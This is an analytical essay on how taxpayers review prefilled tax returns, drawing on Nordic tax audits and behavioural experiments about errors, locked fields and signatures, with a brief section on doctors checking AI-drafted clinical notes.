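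For 2023, 28,700 people had paid in money without a deduction and had not corrected this by October 2024. For 2024, the number was 31,700, and the average excess was about 9,700 kroner. BDO's Mørup obtained these figures from the tax agency and published them in the same newsletter as Byg (2025), *Udskyd bonusudbetalingen til 2026 og spar skat*.

The sums are larger for life annuities. Anyone who paid more than 58,100 kroner into a private annuity in 2024 had to enter the deduction on the notice themselves, and the agency told them to do so, even though the pension company had already reported the payment to it. By the following October, 556 people still had not entered the deduction. Their payments averaged an estimated 165,500 kroner, so each was probably missing out on tens of thousands of kroner in tax savings. A third message goes to people who face a penalty charge because they have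 paid too much into an *aldersopsparing*, a type of pension with no deduction. According to Byg's 2026 guide, there are probably more than 50,000 of them a year, and almost none move the money to reduce the charge.

These errors all cost the taxpayer money, so self-interest can't explain why people leave them. Byg thinks people don't read the messages, which fits with visits of 70 seconds. But some may have read the message without understanding it, or meant to call the pension company and forgotten. The figures also leave out everyone who acted in time. Skattestyrelsen (2024) said in a pension newsletter that it hears every year from people who have paid above the limit, so the messages do reach some people. Without the total number of warnings, we can't tell whether 31,700 is most of the people warned or a small minority.

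In 2020 Skattestyrelsen sent a digital letter to all 56,000 people whose preliminary assessment showed a commuting deduction above 40,000 kroner, asking them to check that it was still right during the pandemic. A little over 10,000 opened their assessment as a result, and more than 90% of those changed the deduction, so the letter led about one recipient in six to make a change. We can't tell from this what share of people with a wrong deduction noticed it, because some recipients, such as nurses and factory workers, may have commuted as before and had nothing to change. Among those who opened the assessment, the share who changed it was high either because people first checked whether they had something to correct, or because only those with a wrong figure bothered to look.

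### Errors for and against the taxpayer

The pension cases show that people don't correct every error that costs them money, and the 2004 complaints suggest that they don't always keep quiet about the other errors. Money therefore doesn't seem to be their only motive, but whether the draft shows a refund or a bill clearly affects how hard they look for changes to make.

*Loss evasion and tax aversion* (Engström, Nordblom and colleagues, 2011) examined the returns of 3.6 million Swedes for the 2006 income year. Each taxpayer's draft return showed a preliminary balance, and the taxpayer could then add a deduction for "other expenses", such as tools and safety clothing that the employer hadn't paid for. Slightly under 4% of people due a small refund claimed the deduction, whether the refund was 100 kronor or 3,000, but among people who owed money, the share rose with the size of the debt.

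A difference like this could arise because people who owe tax have different jobs or incomes. To rule that out, Engström and colleagues compared people who owed a little tax with people due a small refund. Age and sex showed no jump between the two groups at zero, and neither did income after a weighting. They also used the rounding in Swedish withholding. Municipalities set their tax rates to two decimals, but employers withhold at a whole percentage. If an employer withholds 31%, someone whose municipality charges 31.12% ends the year owing a little tax, while someone whose municipality charges 30.83% gets a small refund. People who owed tax because of the rounding claimed the deduction more often.

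The explanation they offer is loss aversion, the greater weight that people give to losses. Suppose a krona is worth *v* to someone due a refund and *λv* to someone who owes. A deduction of *δ* at tax rate *t* saves *tδ* kronor, and claiming it costs *c* in effort or bad conscience, where *c* varies evenly between 0 and some maximum *c̄*. Then:

- of those due a refund, the share who claim is *vtδ/c̄*
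- of those who will still owe money after the deduction, the share who claim is *λvtδ/c̄*

Dividing the second share by the first gives *λ*. Engström and colleagues estimated it at 2.17, meaning that a bill makes people just over twice as likely to claim. Psychologists had found a similar number, 2.25, in laboratory choices about money. The published version, *Tax Compliance and Loss Aversion* (2015), also reports strong causal effects of owing tax.

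In Denmark, Gillitzer and Skov found that people who owed tax were more likely to have claimed their charitable gifts. This suggests that most Danes have less reason to look for mistakes, because their drafts show a refund.

Checking a draft more closely doesn't necessarily make the return more accurate. When the Swedish authority audited random samples of the "other expenses" claims, it rejected 90–95% of them. Some people misunderstood the rules, and others took a chance because small claims were rarely audited and a rejected claim carried no fine. So the people whose drafts showed a bill made more changes, and most of those changes were wrong. The algebra in the earlier sections assumed that reviewers leave correct drafts alone, which is badly wrong here.

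None of this evidence directly compares how people treat errors in their favour with how they treat errors against them. The closest comparison is the change in revenue when Denmark filled in fields that people had previously completed themselves. Revenue should rise if people mainly leave out items that would raise their tax, and fall if they mainly forget their own deductions. The official Danish report *Effekten af digitale stopklodser i skattekontrollen* (2025) estimates that filling in charitable gifts and locking the field costs the state about 16 million kroner a year, or roughly 50 kroner for each person with the deduction. It estimates that filling in gains and losses on securities brings in about 900 million kroner a year. About half a million people sold securities in 2021, so the extra revenue is around 1,800 kroner per seller.

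The errors in taxpayers' favour were therefore far larger by amount, but dishonesty probably doesn't account for all of them. Working out the gain on shares bought in several batches is difficult, and people may forget a sale just as they forget a donation. Share sales also involve much more money than small donations, so the same carelessness would produce a bigger total.

The Norwegian tax authority showed some taxpayers a pop-up message about a holiday property whose value was missing from their return. According to the same Danish report, 53% of those who saw the message entered a value, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Entering it could only raise their wealth tax. The low figure without the message looks like people keeping quiet about an error in their favour, though some had presumably just not thought about it. The message contained nothing most owners wouldn't have known already,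 but some may have concluded from it that the authority knew about the property.

The results of the Finnish reform are harder to explain by self-interest alone. Prefilled returns made it easy for people to leave out other income, but they did so only to a small extent. Deductions fell much more, which cost people money if the dropped claims were legitimate. Fear of being caught may have limited the underreporting of income, since Finns faced a penalty for leaving out income but none for leaving out a deduction.

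I think effort and the size of the sum explain more of these cases than the direction of the error does. Danes kept claiming a commuting deduction worth thousands of kroner but didn't claim a charitable one worth about a hundred, although both omissions from the draft would have cost them money. The annuity savers are an exception, but there were only a few hundred of them. Direction probably matters most for income that people believe the authority can't see. To separate the effect of direction from size and effort, researchers would need to compare similar people who got errors of the same size in opposite directions, in fields that are equally easy to change, and no tax authority has happened to make errors that fit this pattern.

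## What do experiments with wrong prefilled amounts show?

Researchers can put errors into invented tax returns to see who notices, which a tax authority can't do with real ones. They give participants an income, show them a draft return that may be wrong, and let them keep, in real money, whatever is left after tax. Because the researchers know the true figure, they can count how many people correct a wrong one, which nobody could do after the Danish mistakes.

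### A missing contract and a doubled one

Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017), in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, tested 554 working British adults recruited online by a market research company. Each played a taxpayer who had earned 52,300 units from two contracts (25,200 and 27,100) and 20,000 in rent. A thousand units were worth 50 pence. The tax rate was 40%, and the computer audited at most one return in ten. Anyone caught underpaying owed the missing tax plus a penalty of 50% of that amount. Participants earned about £30 on average for about 22 minutes' work.

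One group had to enter their income from the two contracts in a blank field. A second group's field was prefilled with the correct total. A third group's field showed 25,200, which left out the second contract, and a fourth group's showed 77,500, which counted the first contract twice. The form listed the payments behind the prefilled amount, so an attentive participant could see which one was missing or repeated. The instructions warned that prefilled amounts might be inaccurate.

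With a correct draft, 99% of people submitted the right figure, compared with 75% of those who started from a blank field. With a wrong draft, about half did. Of the 82 people whose draft left out a contract, 27 submitted the low figure unchanged. Of the 83 whose draft counted a contract twice, 28 submitted the high figure unchanged and overpaid. A few more in this second group kept the high figure but inflated their expenses, so around 40% of the group left the error in place, according to an earlier version of the paper, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015).

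Overpaying cost these people about £5 at the stated tax rate (£4.50 in the earlier version), roughly a sixth of typical earnings, and they couldn't gain anything by it. The form had only four fields, and participants had the right figures available. Even so, at least a third of them didn't correct a large error that cost them money.

These results give a rough idea of how often drafts must be correct for prefilling to improve on a blank field. Suppose a share *p* of drafts is correct, and that 99% of people with correct drafts and half of those with wrong drafts end up with the right figure. Then the share of prefilled fields that end up right is 0.99*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), compared with 0.75 for blank fields. Prefilling does better if *p* is above about 51%.

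A larger share of drafts has to be correct if all the errors favour the taxpayer and the authority cares about revenue. Average declared income was 58,629 units with a blank field, 61,936 with a correct draft and 49,456 with a draft that was too low. On those figures, about 74% of drafts would have to be correct for prefilling to match the average from a blank field. Fonseca and Grimshaw recommend prefilling only where the authority has extremely reliable data, which is stricter than either threshold.

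### Did people miss the error or keep it?

Someone who leaves an error that lowers her tax may have missed it, or may have noticed it and kept quiet, and her return looks the same either way. Errors that raise her tax are easier to interpret, because she has no financial reason to leave one she has noticed. Researchers can therefore use the errors that raise people's tax to estimate how many of the errors that lower it people missed.

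Let *m* be the share of people who miss an error, whichever way it goes. Let *q* be the share of those who notice an error in their favour and decide to keep it. Then:

- the share who leave an error against them is *m*
- the share who leave an error in their favour is *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*

In the British experiment, the first share was between 34% and 40% and the second was 33%, so the best estimate of *q* is about zero. Inattention alone could explain every favourable error that people left in place. But each group had only about 80 people, so *q* could be as high as a fifth without producing a detectable difference. The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to notice both kinds of error. If people saw the high figure but trusted the tax authority over their own records, the calculation counts them as having missed the error, although their behaviour is closer to automation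 bias.

Other details suggest that at least some people were dishonest. Of the 27 who kept the low figure, 12 also misreported something else in their own favour. These 12 were clearly willing to cheat and may well have noticed the missing contract. The other 15 reported everything else honestly.

Fonseca and Grimshaw also timed the participants. On the blank form, people who underreported took about 90 seconds longer than honest people, perhaps because they were deciding how much to risk. Those who kept the low prefilled figure took 142 seconds on average, no longer than honest people. Fonseca and Grimshaw take this as a sign of inertia. But someone who notices a missing contract and chooses not to report it doesn't have to make up a number, so the timing fits deliberate underreporting almost as well.

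Participants were mostly honest when they could have lied without any risk. One of their expenses depended on the roll of a die, which they threw at home. Reporting a six instead of a one was worth £2, and no audit could disprove it. The reported rolls were close to what fair dice would produce. This makes widespread cheating on the prefilled field less likely but doesn't rule it out, because leaving a wrong figure in place is an omission, and people tend to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts such as lying about a roll.

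The researchers also asked people afterwards how they had filled in the form. In the groups whose prefilled amounts were too low, more people admitted to evading tax, but many more gave answers too vague to classify. Fonseca and Grimshaw couldn't rule out that some people had failed to notice the error.

### When people check their own earnings

In a 2017 laboratory experiment in Cologne, people overlooked very few errors. The 213 participants, mostly undergraduates, searched grids of numbers for the two that added up to 10 and earned 42 cents per grid. They did this for six rounds, writing down their earnings after each one, and then filed a tax return with one field per round. The tax rate was 25%, the chance of an audit was 30%, and anyone caught had to pay twice the tax they had evaded.

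One group of participants got a blank return and a second got a correctly prefilled one. In a third group, three of the six prefilled amounts were too low, and in a fourth, three were too high. The size of each error was random, up to 100% of the true amount. Participants were told to check the figures and could press a button to see their real earnings.

Participants changed about 93% of the wrong amounts. They left 6.9% of those that were too high and 6.3% of those that were too low, so the estimate of *q* is again about zero.

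But noticing an error didn't always lead people to correct it. They raised 67% of the amounts that were too low, though not always to the true figure, and lowered another 27% further. On average they declared 71% of their true income in these fields, compared with 88% for people with correct drafts and 72% for people with blank forms. The Cologne participants who cheated mostly typed in a false number rather than leaving the draft's mistake alone. This design separates the two explanations better than most, because a person who changes one wrong figure to another has at least looked at it.

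The Cologne researchers also concluded that people keep small errors in their favour, but their counts don't support this. Where the amount was too low by no more than half, the average change was close to zero, which they took to mean that people made no changes. But participants left only 6.3% of all the low amounts as they were, so they must have changed most of the small errors too. Some people raised the figure and others lowered it, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

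The wrong drafts had the largest effect on people who disapproved of tax cheating. Those who rated it as never or almost never justifiable declared 97.5% of their income when the draft was correct, but only 66.7% in the fields where the prefilled amount was too low. Among everyone else, the differences between the versions of the form were small enough to be due to chance. People who wouldn't normally cheat may feel less responsible for a wrong figure if somebody else entered it first.

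The British participants left uncorrected about five times as many errors to their own disadvantage as those in Cologne, and several differences between the experiments might explain this. The Cologne participants were in a laboratory, had just earned the money and had written down the amounts. Half of their prefilled fields were wrong, so finding one error gave them a good reason to check the others. The British participants worked online, checked an invented person's income and had only one prefilled field. Real taxpayers check their own income, as people did in Cologne, but few have just written it down, and their prefilled returns are rarely half wrong.

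### Errors worth 13 cents

Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Tax Reporting Behavior*, tested much smaller errors. They had 383 students at two American universities file 20 returns each. Some groups' forms were prefilled with a standard deduction of 400 or 600 laboratory dollars, which was the wrong one a quarter of the time. The students knew which deduction they were entitled to. At a 50% tax rate, each error changed the tax owed by 100 laboratory dollars, or about 13 cents.

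Even with blank forms, students claimed an average of 111% of the deductions they were allowed. They claimed 112% when the prefilled deduction was correct, 96% when it was too low and 138% when it was too high, so their claims moved in the direction of the error. But after Bruner and colleagues adjusted for income, audit risk and other differences, they couldn't statistically distinguish the deductions claimed on either kind of wrong draft from those on blank forms. These averages also can't show how many students noticed the error.

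The experiment could have separated inattention from dishonesty, because the researchers varied the risk of an audit and told the students what it was. Anyone caught underpaying had to pay the missing tax plus a penalty of three times that amount. At a 10% audit risk, each dollar of evaded tax cost 40 cents on average, so students could expect to gain by leaving an error in their favour. At a 50% risk it cost two dollars on average, so a student who left such an error had probably missed it, unless she liked taking risks. However, Bruner and colleagues report the effect of wrong deductions averaged over all the audit risks.

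Prefilling also changed what students did elsewhere on the form. The form never prefilled their "off the record" income, which the authority would find only in a full audit. Students reported 86% of this income on blank forms but only 77% when the other fields were correctly prefilled. Bruner and colleagues speculate that students may have concentrated their evasion on the line the authority hadn't filled in.

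### Income the draft leaves out

Off-the-record income, such as a waiter's cash tips, is common. Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021), in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, ran two online experiments on how Americans might treat such income if the government sent them prefilled returns, as some senators had proposed. Compared with people who completed the whole return themselves, people were less compliant when the draft left the income out and more compliant when it included an estimate. A conference paper with very similar results, *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Decision Reference Points*, describes an experiment with 297 experienced taxpayers.

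The estimate may have reminded people who forgot about their tips, and it may have made it harder for people who remembered them to hide them, since they had to remove or reduce a figure the government had entered. Both effects would raise compliance, so this comparison can't show how much of the original shortfall was due to forgetfulness. The Norwegian message about missing holiday properties has the same ambiguity. Researchers could have learned more by also leaving out something that would have saved people money, such as a deduction.

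Doxey and colleagues also found evidence that prefilling removes the usual difference between people who owe tax and people due a refund. This is hard to reconcile with the Swedish returns for 2006, where the difference appeared on prefilled drafts. The Swedes were handling their own money, so their behaviour is probably the better guide to real returns.

The newest of these experiments suggests that willingness to report income matters as well as attention. In *Pre-Populated Tax Returns*, Schwebke, Brink and colleagues (2024) gave some people a prefilled return and others blank tax software, and varied what they heard about public opinion of the system and of the US tax authority. People with prefilled returns were less compliant, but this effect was weaker when they heard that public opinion of both was favourable. Hearing that other people like the tax authority doesn't help anyone spot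 missing income, but it might make them more willing to report it, although it might also make them take the whole task more seriously.

Prefilling sometimes makes people more honest. In *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns*, Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues (2021) found that people evaded less tax when their deductions were prefilled than when they started with a blank form. This matches the Cologne result for correct drafts. When the draft is correct, a person who wants to overclaim has to replace a true number with a false one, which is probably harder to excuse than writing a false number in an empty box.

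### Locks, warnings and confirmations

Fonseca and Grimshaw also tried to undo the harm caused by drafts that left out a contract. Three more groups got the low figure of 25,200 along with an obstacle or message.

People in one group had to tick a box to unlock the field for editing, then tick it again to confirm the new amount. In another group, everyone saw a message that most people in their circumstances entered more than 40,000 and that lower amounts were more likely to be audited. They had to tick a box to proceed. People in the last group saw the same message only if they entered less than 40,000.

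| Version of the form | Prefilled amount | Average income declared |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | none | 58,629 |
| Contract missing | 25,200 | 49,456 |
| Contract missing, field had to be unlocked | 25,200 | 44,547 |
| Contract missing, message always shown | 25,200 | 52,190 |
| Contract missing, message shown after a low entry | 25,200 | 55,660 |

The lock raised the share of people who kept the wrong figure from just over 30% to almost 50%. Unlike the locked fields in Danish returns, this one could still be edited with an extra click or two, but that small effort seems to have discouraged people from correcting the figure. The lock may also have made the figure seem more official, or given people an excuse to leave it.

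The permanent message had no clear effect. The message that responded to a low entry raised the share of people who entered the right amount in the prefilled field by about 20 percentage points, and brought average declared income close to the level for blank forms. It didn't significantly change the share whose whole return was correct.

Fonseca and Grimshaw argue that the failure of the permanent message is evidence against inattention as the explanation. If people had overlooked the missing contract, a message about amounts below 40,000 should have alerted them. But people often ignore text that is always on the screen, just as some Danish savers apparently ignore the pension warnings on their notices. The responsive message both pointed to a possible error and threatened an audit, so it could have worked on careless people, dishonest people or both.

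Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues (2020), in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, tested a confirmation without any such threat. They asked participants to report their correct liabilities on returns that were blank, prefilled correctly, or prefilled to overstate or understate what they owed. Some participants also had to confirm that each amount was accurate. Compliance was highest with correct drafts, followed by blank returns, drafts that overstated the liability, and drafts that understated it.

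Confirming each amount raised compliance only when the draft overstated the liability. A plausible explanation is that confirming the amounts made people check them, and that they then corrected errors that would have cost them money but kept errors in their favour. If inattention alone explained why people left favourable errors, confirmation should have reduced those errors too. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that both morality and defaults shape how people respond to prefilled returns.

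This conflicts with the estimate from the British experiment, where inattention was enough to explain the favourable errors. Finding an effect for one kind of draft and none for the other doesn't prove that the effects differ, because the second may have been too small to detect. The British estimate is also imprecise. Most likely, many people miss the error and some of those who notice it keep quiet, in proportions that depend on the form, the stakes and who is filing.

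### Does a signature make people more careful?

Swedish ministers defended the duty to approve a return by arguing that signing makes people stand behind the figures. For several years, a famous study seemed to show that signing makes people much more honest if the signature is in the right place.

In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people were more honest when they signed a statement of honest intent at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Signing first was meant to get people thinking about ethics in time to influence what they wrote. Two of the three experiments were done in a laboratory, and the third was a field experiment at a car insurance company with a sample of 13,488. Moving a signature line costs almost nothing, and various government agencies adopted the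 practice.

The finding then failed to replicate. Three researchers, including one author of the original paper, tried to extend it in five experiments with 4,559 participants and found no effect. They and the other four original authors also repeated the first laboratory experiment, with a large sample and a plan registered in advance, and again found no effect. All seven published the results in Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. In Scientific American's *When We’re Wrong, It’s Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, they explained that they wanted to update the record after the original paper had been cited hundreds of times.

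In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines the evidence behind published research, presented signs that the field experiment's data were fabricated. Outside researchers had uncovered most of the evidence. The journal retracted the paper that September, as Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted* reported. Two years later, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* also raised problems with the data from the first laboratory experiment. In a statement about the paper, its coauthor Mazar (2023) summed up the replication attempts as "all null effects".

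There is now no good reason to think that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top than when they sign at the bottom. In laboratory cheating tasks, merely signing a form doesn't seem to reduce dishonesty at all, wherever the signature goes. In several other laboratory studies, people who explicitly pledged beforehand to be honest cheated less than people who made no pledge. A pledge is more demanding than a routine signature, so these results may not apply to a Swede who approves her return by text message.

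This research also measures honesty, not how closely people read. Participants in a cheating task know the truth and choose whether to report it, while a careless taxpayer doesn't know that the draft is wrong. A signature could make people more honest without making them read more closely, or vice versa.

The Swedish belief that approval makes people check more carefully remains untested. To test it, researchers would have to give people drafts containing errors that cost them money, require only half of the people to sign, and compare how many errors each group corrected. None of these experiments did that. The experiment by Van Dijk and colleagues comes closest, but people had to confirm each amount separately, which is more demanding than approving the whole return once.

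### When the reviewer has nothing to gain

A doctor gains nothing from an AI-drafted note that lists an allergy her patient doesn't have. She is most like the participants whose drafts overstated their income, who also had no reason to keep the error. In the earlier notation, the share of errors they left in place is *m*, and *q* doesn't matter. That share was 34–40% in the British experiment and about 7% in Cologne.

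Those numbers are too far apart for either to be a good forecast for doctors, but the reasons for the gap may be useful. The Cologne participants had recorded the truth themselves minutes before, and they soon learned that the draft was unreliable. A doctor who signs a note straight after the consultation is in a similar position, except that she has only her memory to check it against. If she signs at the end of the day, after weeks of accurate drafts, she is in a worse position to catch errors than either group.

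The taxpayers also had a stronger financial reason to check. An overstated income cost them money, whereas a false allergy in the notes mainly harms the patient. The doctor may care about that more than a participant cares about £5, but she doesn't see the harm when she signs. Not checking saves her time whether or not the note contains an error, so she can benefit from leaving an error in place even if she gains nothing from the error itself.

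The results for errors in the taxpayer's favour are a poor guide to how a reviewer of AI-drafted work would behave. Some people who leave out tips or keep an understated income do so deliberately, and a reviewer who gains nothing from an error might do better. For the same reason, a threat of audits that works on tax evaders might do little for a reviewer who misses errors because she is tired.

The results on form design probably transfer better. Asking people to confirm each amount helped in the case where they had no motive to keep the error. The results for the lock are a reason to be wary of making corrections harder, although Fonseca and Grimshaw tested the lock only on an error in people's favour. Their responsive message would be hard to copy, because they knew the true income and could choose a threshold between it and the wrong figure. Software that checks an AI-drafted note has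 no correct answer to compare the note with unless one is already in the patient's records.

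## What keeps prefilled returns accurate?

In the British experiment, at least a third of the participants left an error in the draft even though it cost them money. Yet the Danish tax authority audited citizens' returns for 2012 and estimated that only 0.3% of the tax due was missing. Both results can be true if wrong figures seldom get into the draft, or if something other than the citizen's review catches them.

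### The Danish audit experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* by Kleven and colleagues (2011), who worked with the Danish tax authority. Audits are rare and penalties modest, so standard economic theory predicts far more tax evasion than researchers find. The title refers to two possible explanations. People may be unwilling to cheat because of guilt or social norms, or unable to because someone else has already told the authority what they earned.

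The experiment involved more than 40,000 randomly selected people. In 2007 the authority audited about 20,000 of them rigorously and without warning, ignoring the risk flags it normally uses to choose cases. It left another random group unaudited, and in 2008 it sent some people letters threatening an audit. Kreiner (2020), one of the researchers, gives the main results in *Lessons about tax evasion and tax avoidance*.

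The auditors corrected the income of 10.7% of the people they audited. Most of these had declared too little, and the undeclared amounts came to 2.3% of all net income. Where the income came from made an enormous difference. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties had reported and 41.5% for income that only the taxpayer could report. If *s* is the share of income that third parties report, the overall rate in per cent is

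0.3*s* + 41.5(1 − *s*).

In Denmark, third parties reported 95% of income (*s* = 0.95), which gives an overall evasion rate of about 2.4%, matching the measured rate apart from rounding. Nearly nine tenths of the evaded income came from the 5% that people had to report themselves. If third parties had reported only 80% of income and people had evaded at the same rates on each type, the overall rate would have been 8.5%.

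Employees who had to report their own wages, however, would probably not leave out 41.5% of them. Self-reported income comes largely from small businesses and other sources that are easier to hide and harder to calculate than a salary. The authority chose whom to audit at random, but it didn't randomly assign which income third parties would report.

The 0.3% is also weak evidence that the third parties were right. It is so low because people rarely declared less than their employer or bank had already reported to the authority. If an employer reported too little and the employee let it stand, the two figures agreed. The audits were better at finding errors in the taxpayer's favour than errors against her. They missed the unclaimed charitable gifts, and Gillitzer and Skov conclude that such audits exaggerate evasion relative to the deductions people fail to claim.

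Share income provides something closer to a test of third-party reporting. The 2007 audits found that it had an evasion rate of 5.0%. In March 2009, Parliament adopted a tax reform that required banks to report purchases and sales, so that the authority could calculate gains and losses itself. The University of Copenhagen's *Analysis of 20,000 taxpayers led to new tax rules* traces this change to the audit findings. In 2010, share and capital income together accounted for half of all errors by value in citizens' returns. By 2012 they accounted for less than 30%, and the proportion of this income that was wrong had halved. Other things changed in those years, including the stock market, but the improvement came where the reporting rules had changed, and nobody has suggested that taxpayers began reading that part of the form more carefully.

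### What the official Danish figures measure

The figure of 0.3% for 2012 comes from *Borgernes efterlevelse af skattereglerne* (2015), a report by SKAT, then the Danish tax authority. SKAT audited 5,064 wage earners and people on benefits and estimated that 6.7% of citizens, or 282,000 people, had an error in their return. Of these, 216,000 had paid too little tax and 47,000 too much. The rest had errors that didn't change their tax. The net loss was about 1.0 billion kroner, out of more than 300 billion due. The Danish tax ministry's fact sheet *Meget få fejl i danskernes årsopgørelse* credits the low figure mainly to third-party reports and locked fields.

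The 0.3% figure is slightly too low because it compares the errors of a fifth of taxpayers with the tax that everybody owes. SKAT had classed the other 80% of citizens as low-risk and audited only 600 of them. It found 16 people with errors, too few for a reliable estimate when each person audited represented about 5,600 others, so it left the group out of its total. Its rough estimate for the group was half a billion kroner, give or take 89%. Including it raises the loss to 1.5 billion kroner, or about 0.5% of the tax due, which is still very low. The figure also omits undeclared work, which the authority would not discover however carefully anyone read the returns.

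The newer audits show more people making errors. According to Skattestyrelsen's *Langt størstedelen af borgerne efterlever skattereglerne* (2025), 86% of citizens reported correctly for 2022, 13% made simple errors and 1% made serious ones. The share reporting correctly was 80% the year before and between 84% and 86% in the three years before that.

Most of these errors were in a few deductions that people enter themselves. An estimated 330,000 commuting deductions were wrong, or 36% of those claimed. For the travel deduction, which covers food and lodging on work trips, the error rate was 63%, or about 80,000 people. For household services and home improvements it was 24%, or about 75,000 people. That last rate had been much higher in 2021, and the number of errors roughly halved afterwards. Skattestyrelsen attributes the fall partly to the temporary abolition of the complicated deduction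 for home improvements, which removed a source of errors without requiring people to be more careful.

A rate of 86% is compatible with a tiny loss of tax because the errors, though common, are small. Miscounting working days by ten is an error, just as hiding a second salary is, but it costs the state perhaps a hundred kroner.

These audits can't show that people check their drafts well because, like the audits for 2017, they treat the figures from employers and banks as correct. If every field on a person's notice is locked, the agency counts her as having followed the rules, whether she checked every line or never logged in. This method is part of the reason all the known errors are in the boxes people fill in themselves.

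### Sweden's tax gap

Sweden's newest estimates account for errors in employers' reports. Skatteverket's *Skattefelsrapport 2025* (2026) defines the tax gap as the difference between the tax that would be due if everyone reported correctly and the tax the agency set after its checks. For 2020–2022, the gap was 1.2% of the tax on individuals' earned income, or 11.1 billion kronor a year, and 7.1% of the tax on their capital income, or 7.8 billion.

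The gap for earned income has three parts:

| Source of the error | Gap per year (billion kronor) | Share of tax on earned income |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits that employers left out or misreported | 5.8 | 0.61% |
| Income from people's own businesses | 3.0 | 0.31% |
| Wrong work-related deductions | 2.4 | 0.25% |

The last row is the most similar to what the Danish audits measure. Its 0.25% is close to the Danish 0.3%, although the Danish figure also covers share and capital income. Most of the difference between the headline figures of 0.3% and 1.2% probably comes from what each authority counted, so those figures don't show that Danes are four times as accurate as Swedes.

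To estimate errors in deductions, Skatteverket checked a random sample of people who had changed or added something in the draft. It assumed that people who left the draft alone had no errors that such a check could find, because the agency had already used everything it knew to fill in the form. The estimate could therefore miss errors in unchanged drafts, as in Denmark. Almost all of the lost tax came from commuting deductions, where about 60% of the tax savings people claimed in 2021–2022 were unjustified. Separate random checks found that between 41% and 53% were unjustified in each year from 2021 to 2024.

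The first row of the table comes from audits of firms, so it estimates how much the third parties themselves get wrong. Employers' errors cost more than twice as much as citizens' wrong deductions. But nearly all of the loss from employers' errors came from small and medium-sized firms, where it equalled 2.7% of the employees' income tax, compared with 0.07% in large firms and 0.01% in public bodies.

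The main cause in small firms was owners charging private expenses to the business or using its property themselves. An owner who does this and also draws a salary is both the employer who reports and the taxpayer who reviews the report, so there is no real third party. He already knows if his return leaves out a benefit, such as a holiday the business paid for. Third-party reports seem to be extremely accurate when the reporter is independent and has nothing to gain, and much less accurate otherwise.

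Income can also be missing from both the report and the return. In another study, Skatteverket estimated that Swedes earned 97 billion kronor a year in undeclared labour income from 2017 to 2022, about 5% of all labour income. The tax-gap figures miss some of this because they mainly cover what an audit can find. For capital income, the agency attributes the larger gap partly to people not knowing the rules for cryptocurrency, foreign income and the sale of homes and securities. The draft is least complete in these areas, and the taxpayer has to do the most work on them.

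### How good are the employers' reports?

In Denmark, wages, benefits and pensions reach the tax agency through a shared income register. According to *Effekten af digitale stopklodser i skattekontrollen*, the agency's random checks found these reports more than 99% accurate, measured by the tax they account for. More than 1% of drafts could still be wrong, because this measure counts tax rather than drafts. Suppose that the errors added up to 1% of all wages. If each error were a missing month's pay, 12% of employees would have a wrong figure in their draft, compared with 1% if each were a missing year's pay.

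Software rejects many faulty reports before anyone sees them. The income register runs 210 automatic checks on submissions from about 230,000 firms and stops around a million submissions a year. A similar system for banks and other financial firms runs 611 checks and stops about 700,000. These checks can catch a report that is incomplete or contradicts itself, but they could easily miss a wage that is wrong by a plausible amount.

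Officials also inspect the reporting bodies. In one set of 252 inspections, they found breaches of the rules in 53%, or roughly 134 bodies. Officials had picked the 252 for their risk of errors, so breaches should be less common among reporting bodies as a whole. The percentage also counts bodies with breaches, so it is not an error rate for returns. A breach at one firm might put a wrong figure in thousands of drafts, in one or in none. Nor does the percentage measure the sums involved.

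Still, the audits of citizens treat third-party data as correct by definition, and the 53% is a reason not to. To learn how many drafts contain a wrong prefilled figure, the agency would have to pick returns at random and compare the figures with payslips, contracts and bank records. The Swedish audits of firms are a step in this direction, but they estimate lost tax and don't count wrong drafts.

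Wage data is also likely to be good because employees see their pay every month, and someone who gets too little will usually complain long before the tax notice is available. Many errors therefore have a good chance of being corrected without anyone reviewing a tax return. This check works less well for a benefit such as a company car, because few employees could calculate its taxable value.

### Figures the citizen can't change

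Denmark locked the first field against taxpayer edits for the 2008 income year. By 2012 it had locked 16 fields, which covered 89% of the tax base. The figures for 2020 show that an ordinary Dane can still edit only a little of the return. In these figures, "wage earners" includes pensioners and students, and the amounts exclude foreign income.

| Group | Amounts | Locked | Prefilled but editable | Entered by the taxpayer |
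|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earners | Income | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Wage earners | Deductions | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| People with simple businesses | Income | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| People with simple businesses | Deductions | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Other business owners | Income | 44% | 1% | 55% |
| Other business owners | Deductions | 38% | 4% | 58% |

Someone who finds an error in a locked field has to contact the body that reported it or the tax authority. This makes it hard to understate a salary, but it also makes an honest correction slower. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the reports are wrong. Let *w* be the share of prefilled figures that are wrong, *c* the share of those that people would correct if they could edit them, and *b* the share of right figures that they would change to wrong ones. Then:

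- with a locked field, the share of figures that end up wrong is *w*
- with an open field, it is *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*b*

The British participants corrected about half of the wrong figures and spoiled about 1% of the right ones. If real taxpayers did the same and 1% of the prefilled figures were wrong, letting them edit the figures would leave about 1.5% wrong, so locking the figures would be better. The two options leave the same number of errors when about 2% of the prefilled figures are wrong. If 20% were wrong, as might happen with a draft from a less reliable source, editing would cut the errors to about 11%, and locking would be much worse.

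This comparison makes the lock look slightly worse than it is, since people can still phone their employer to have a locked figure corrected. But the British experiment suggests that even an extra click deters some people, and a phone call is more trouble. By locking 95% of wage earners' income, Denmark has in effect chosen to trust employers' reports over citizens' edits. That was reasonable given the evasion rates in the 2007 audits.

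### Blocks, verification and later audits

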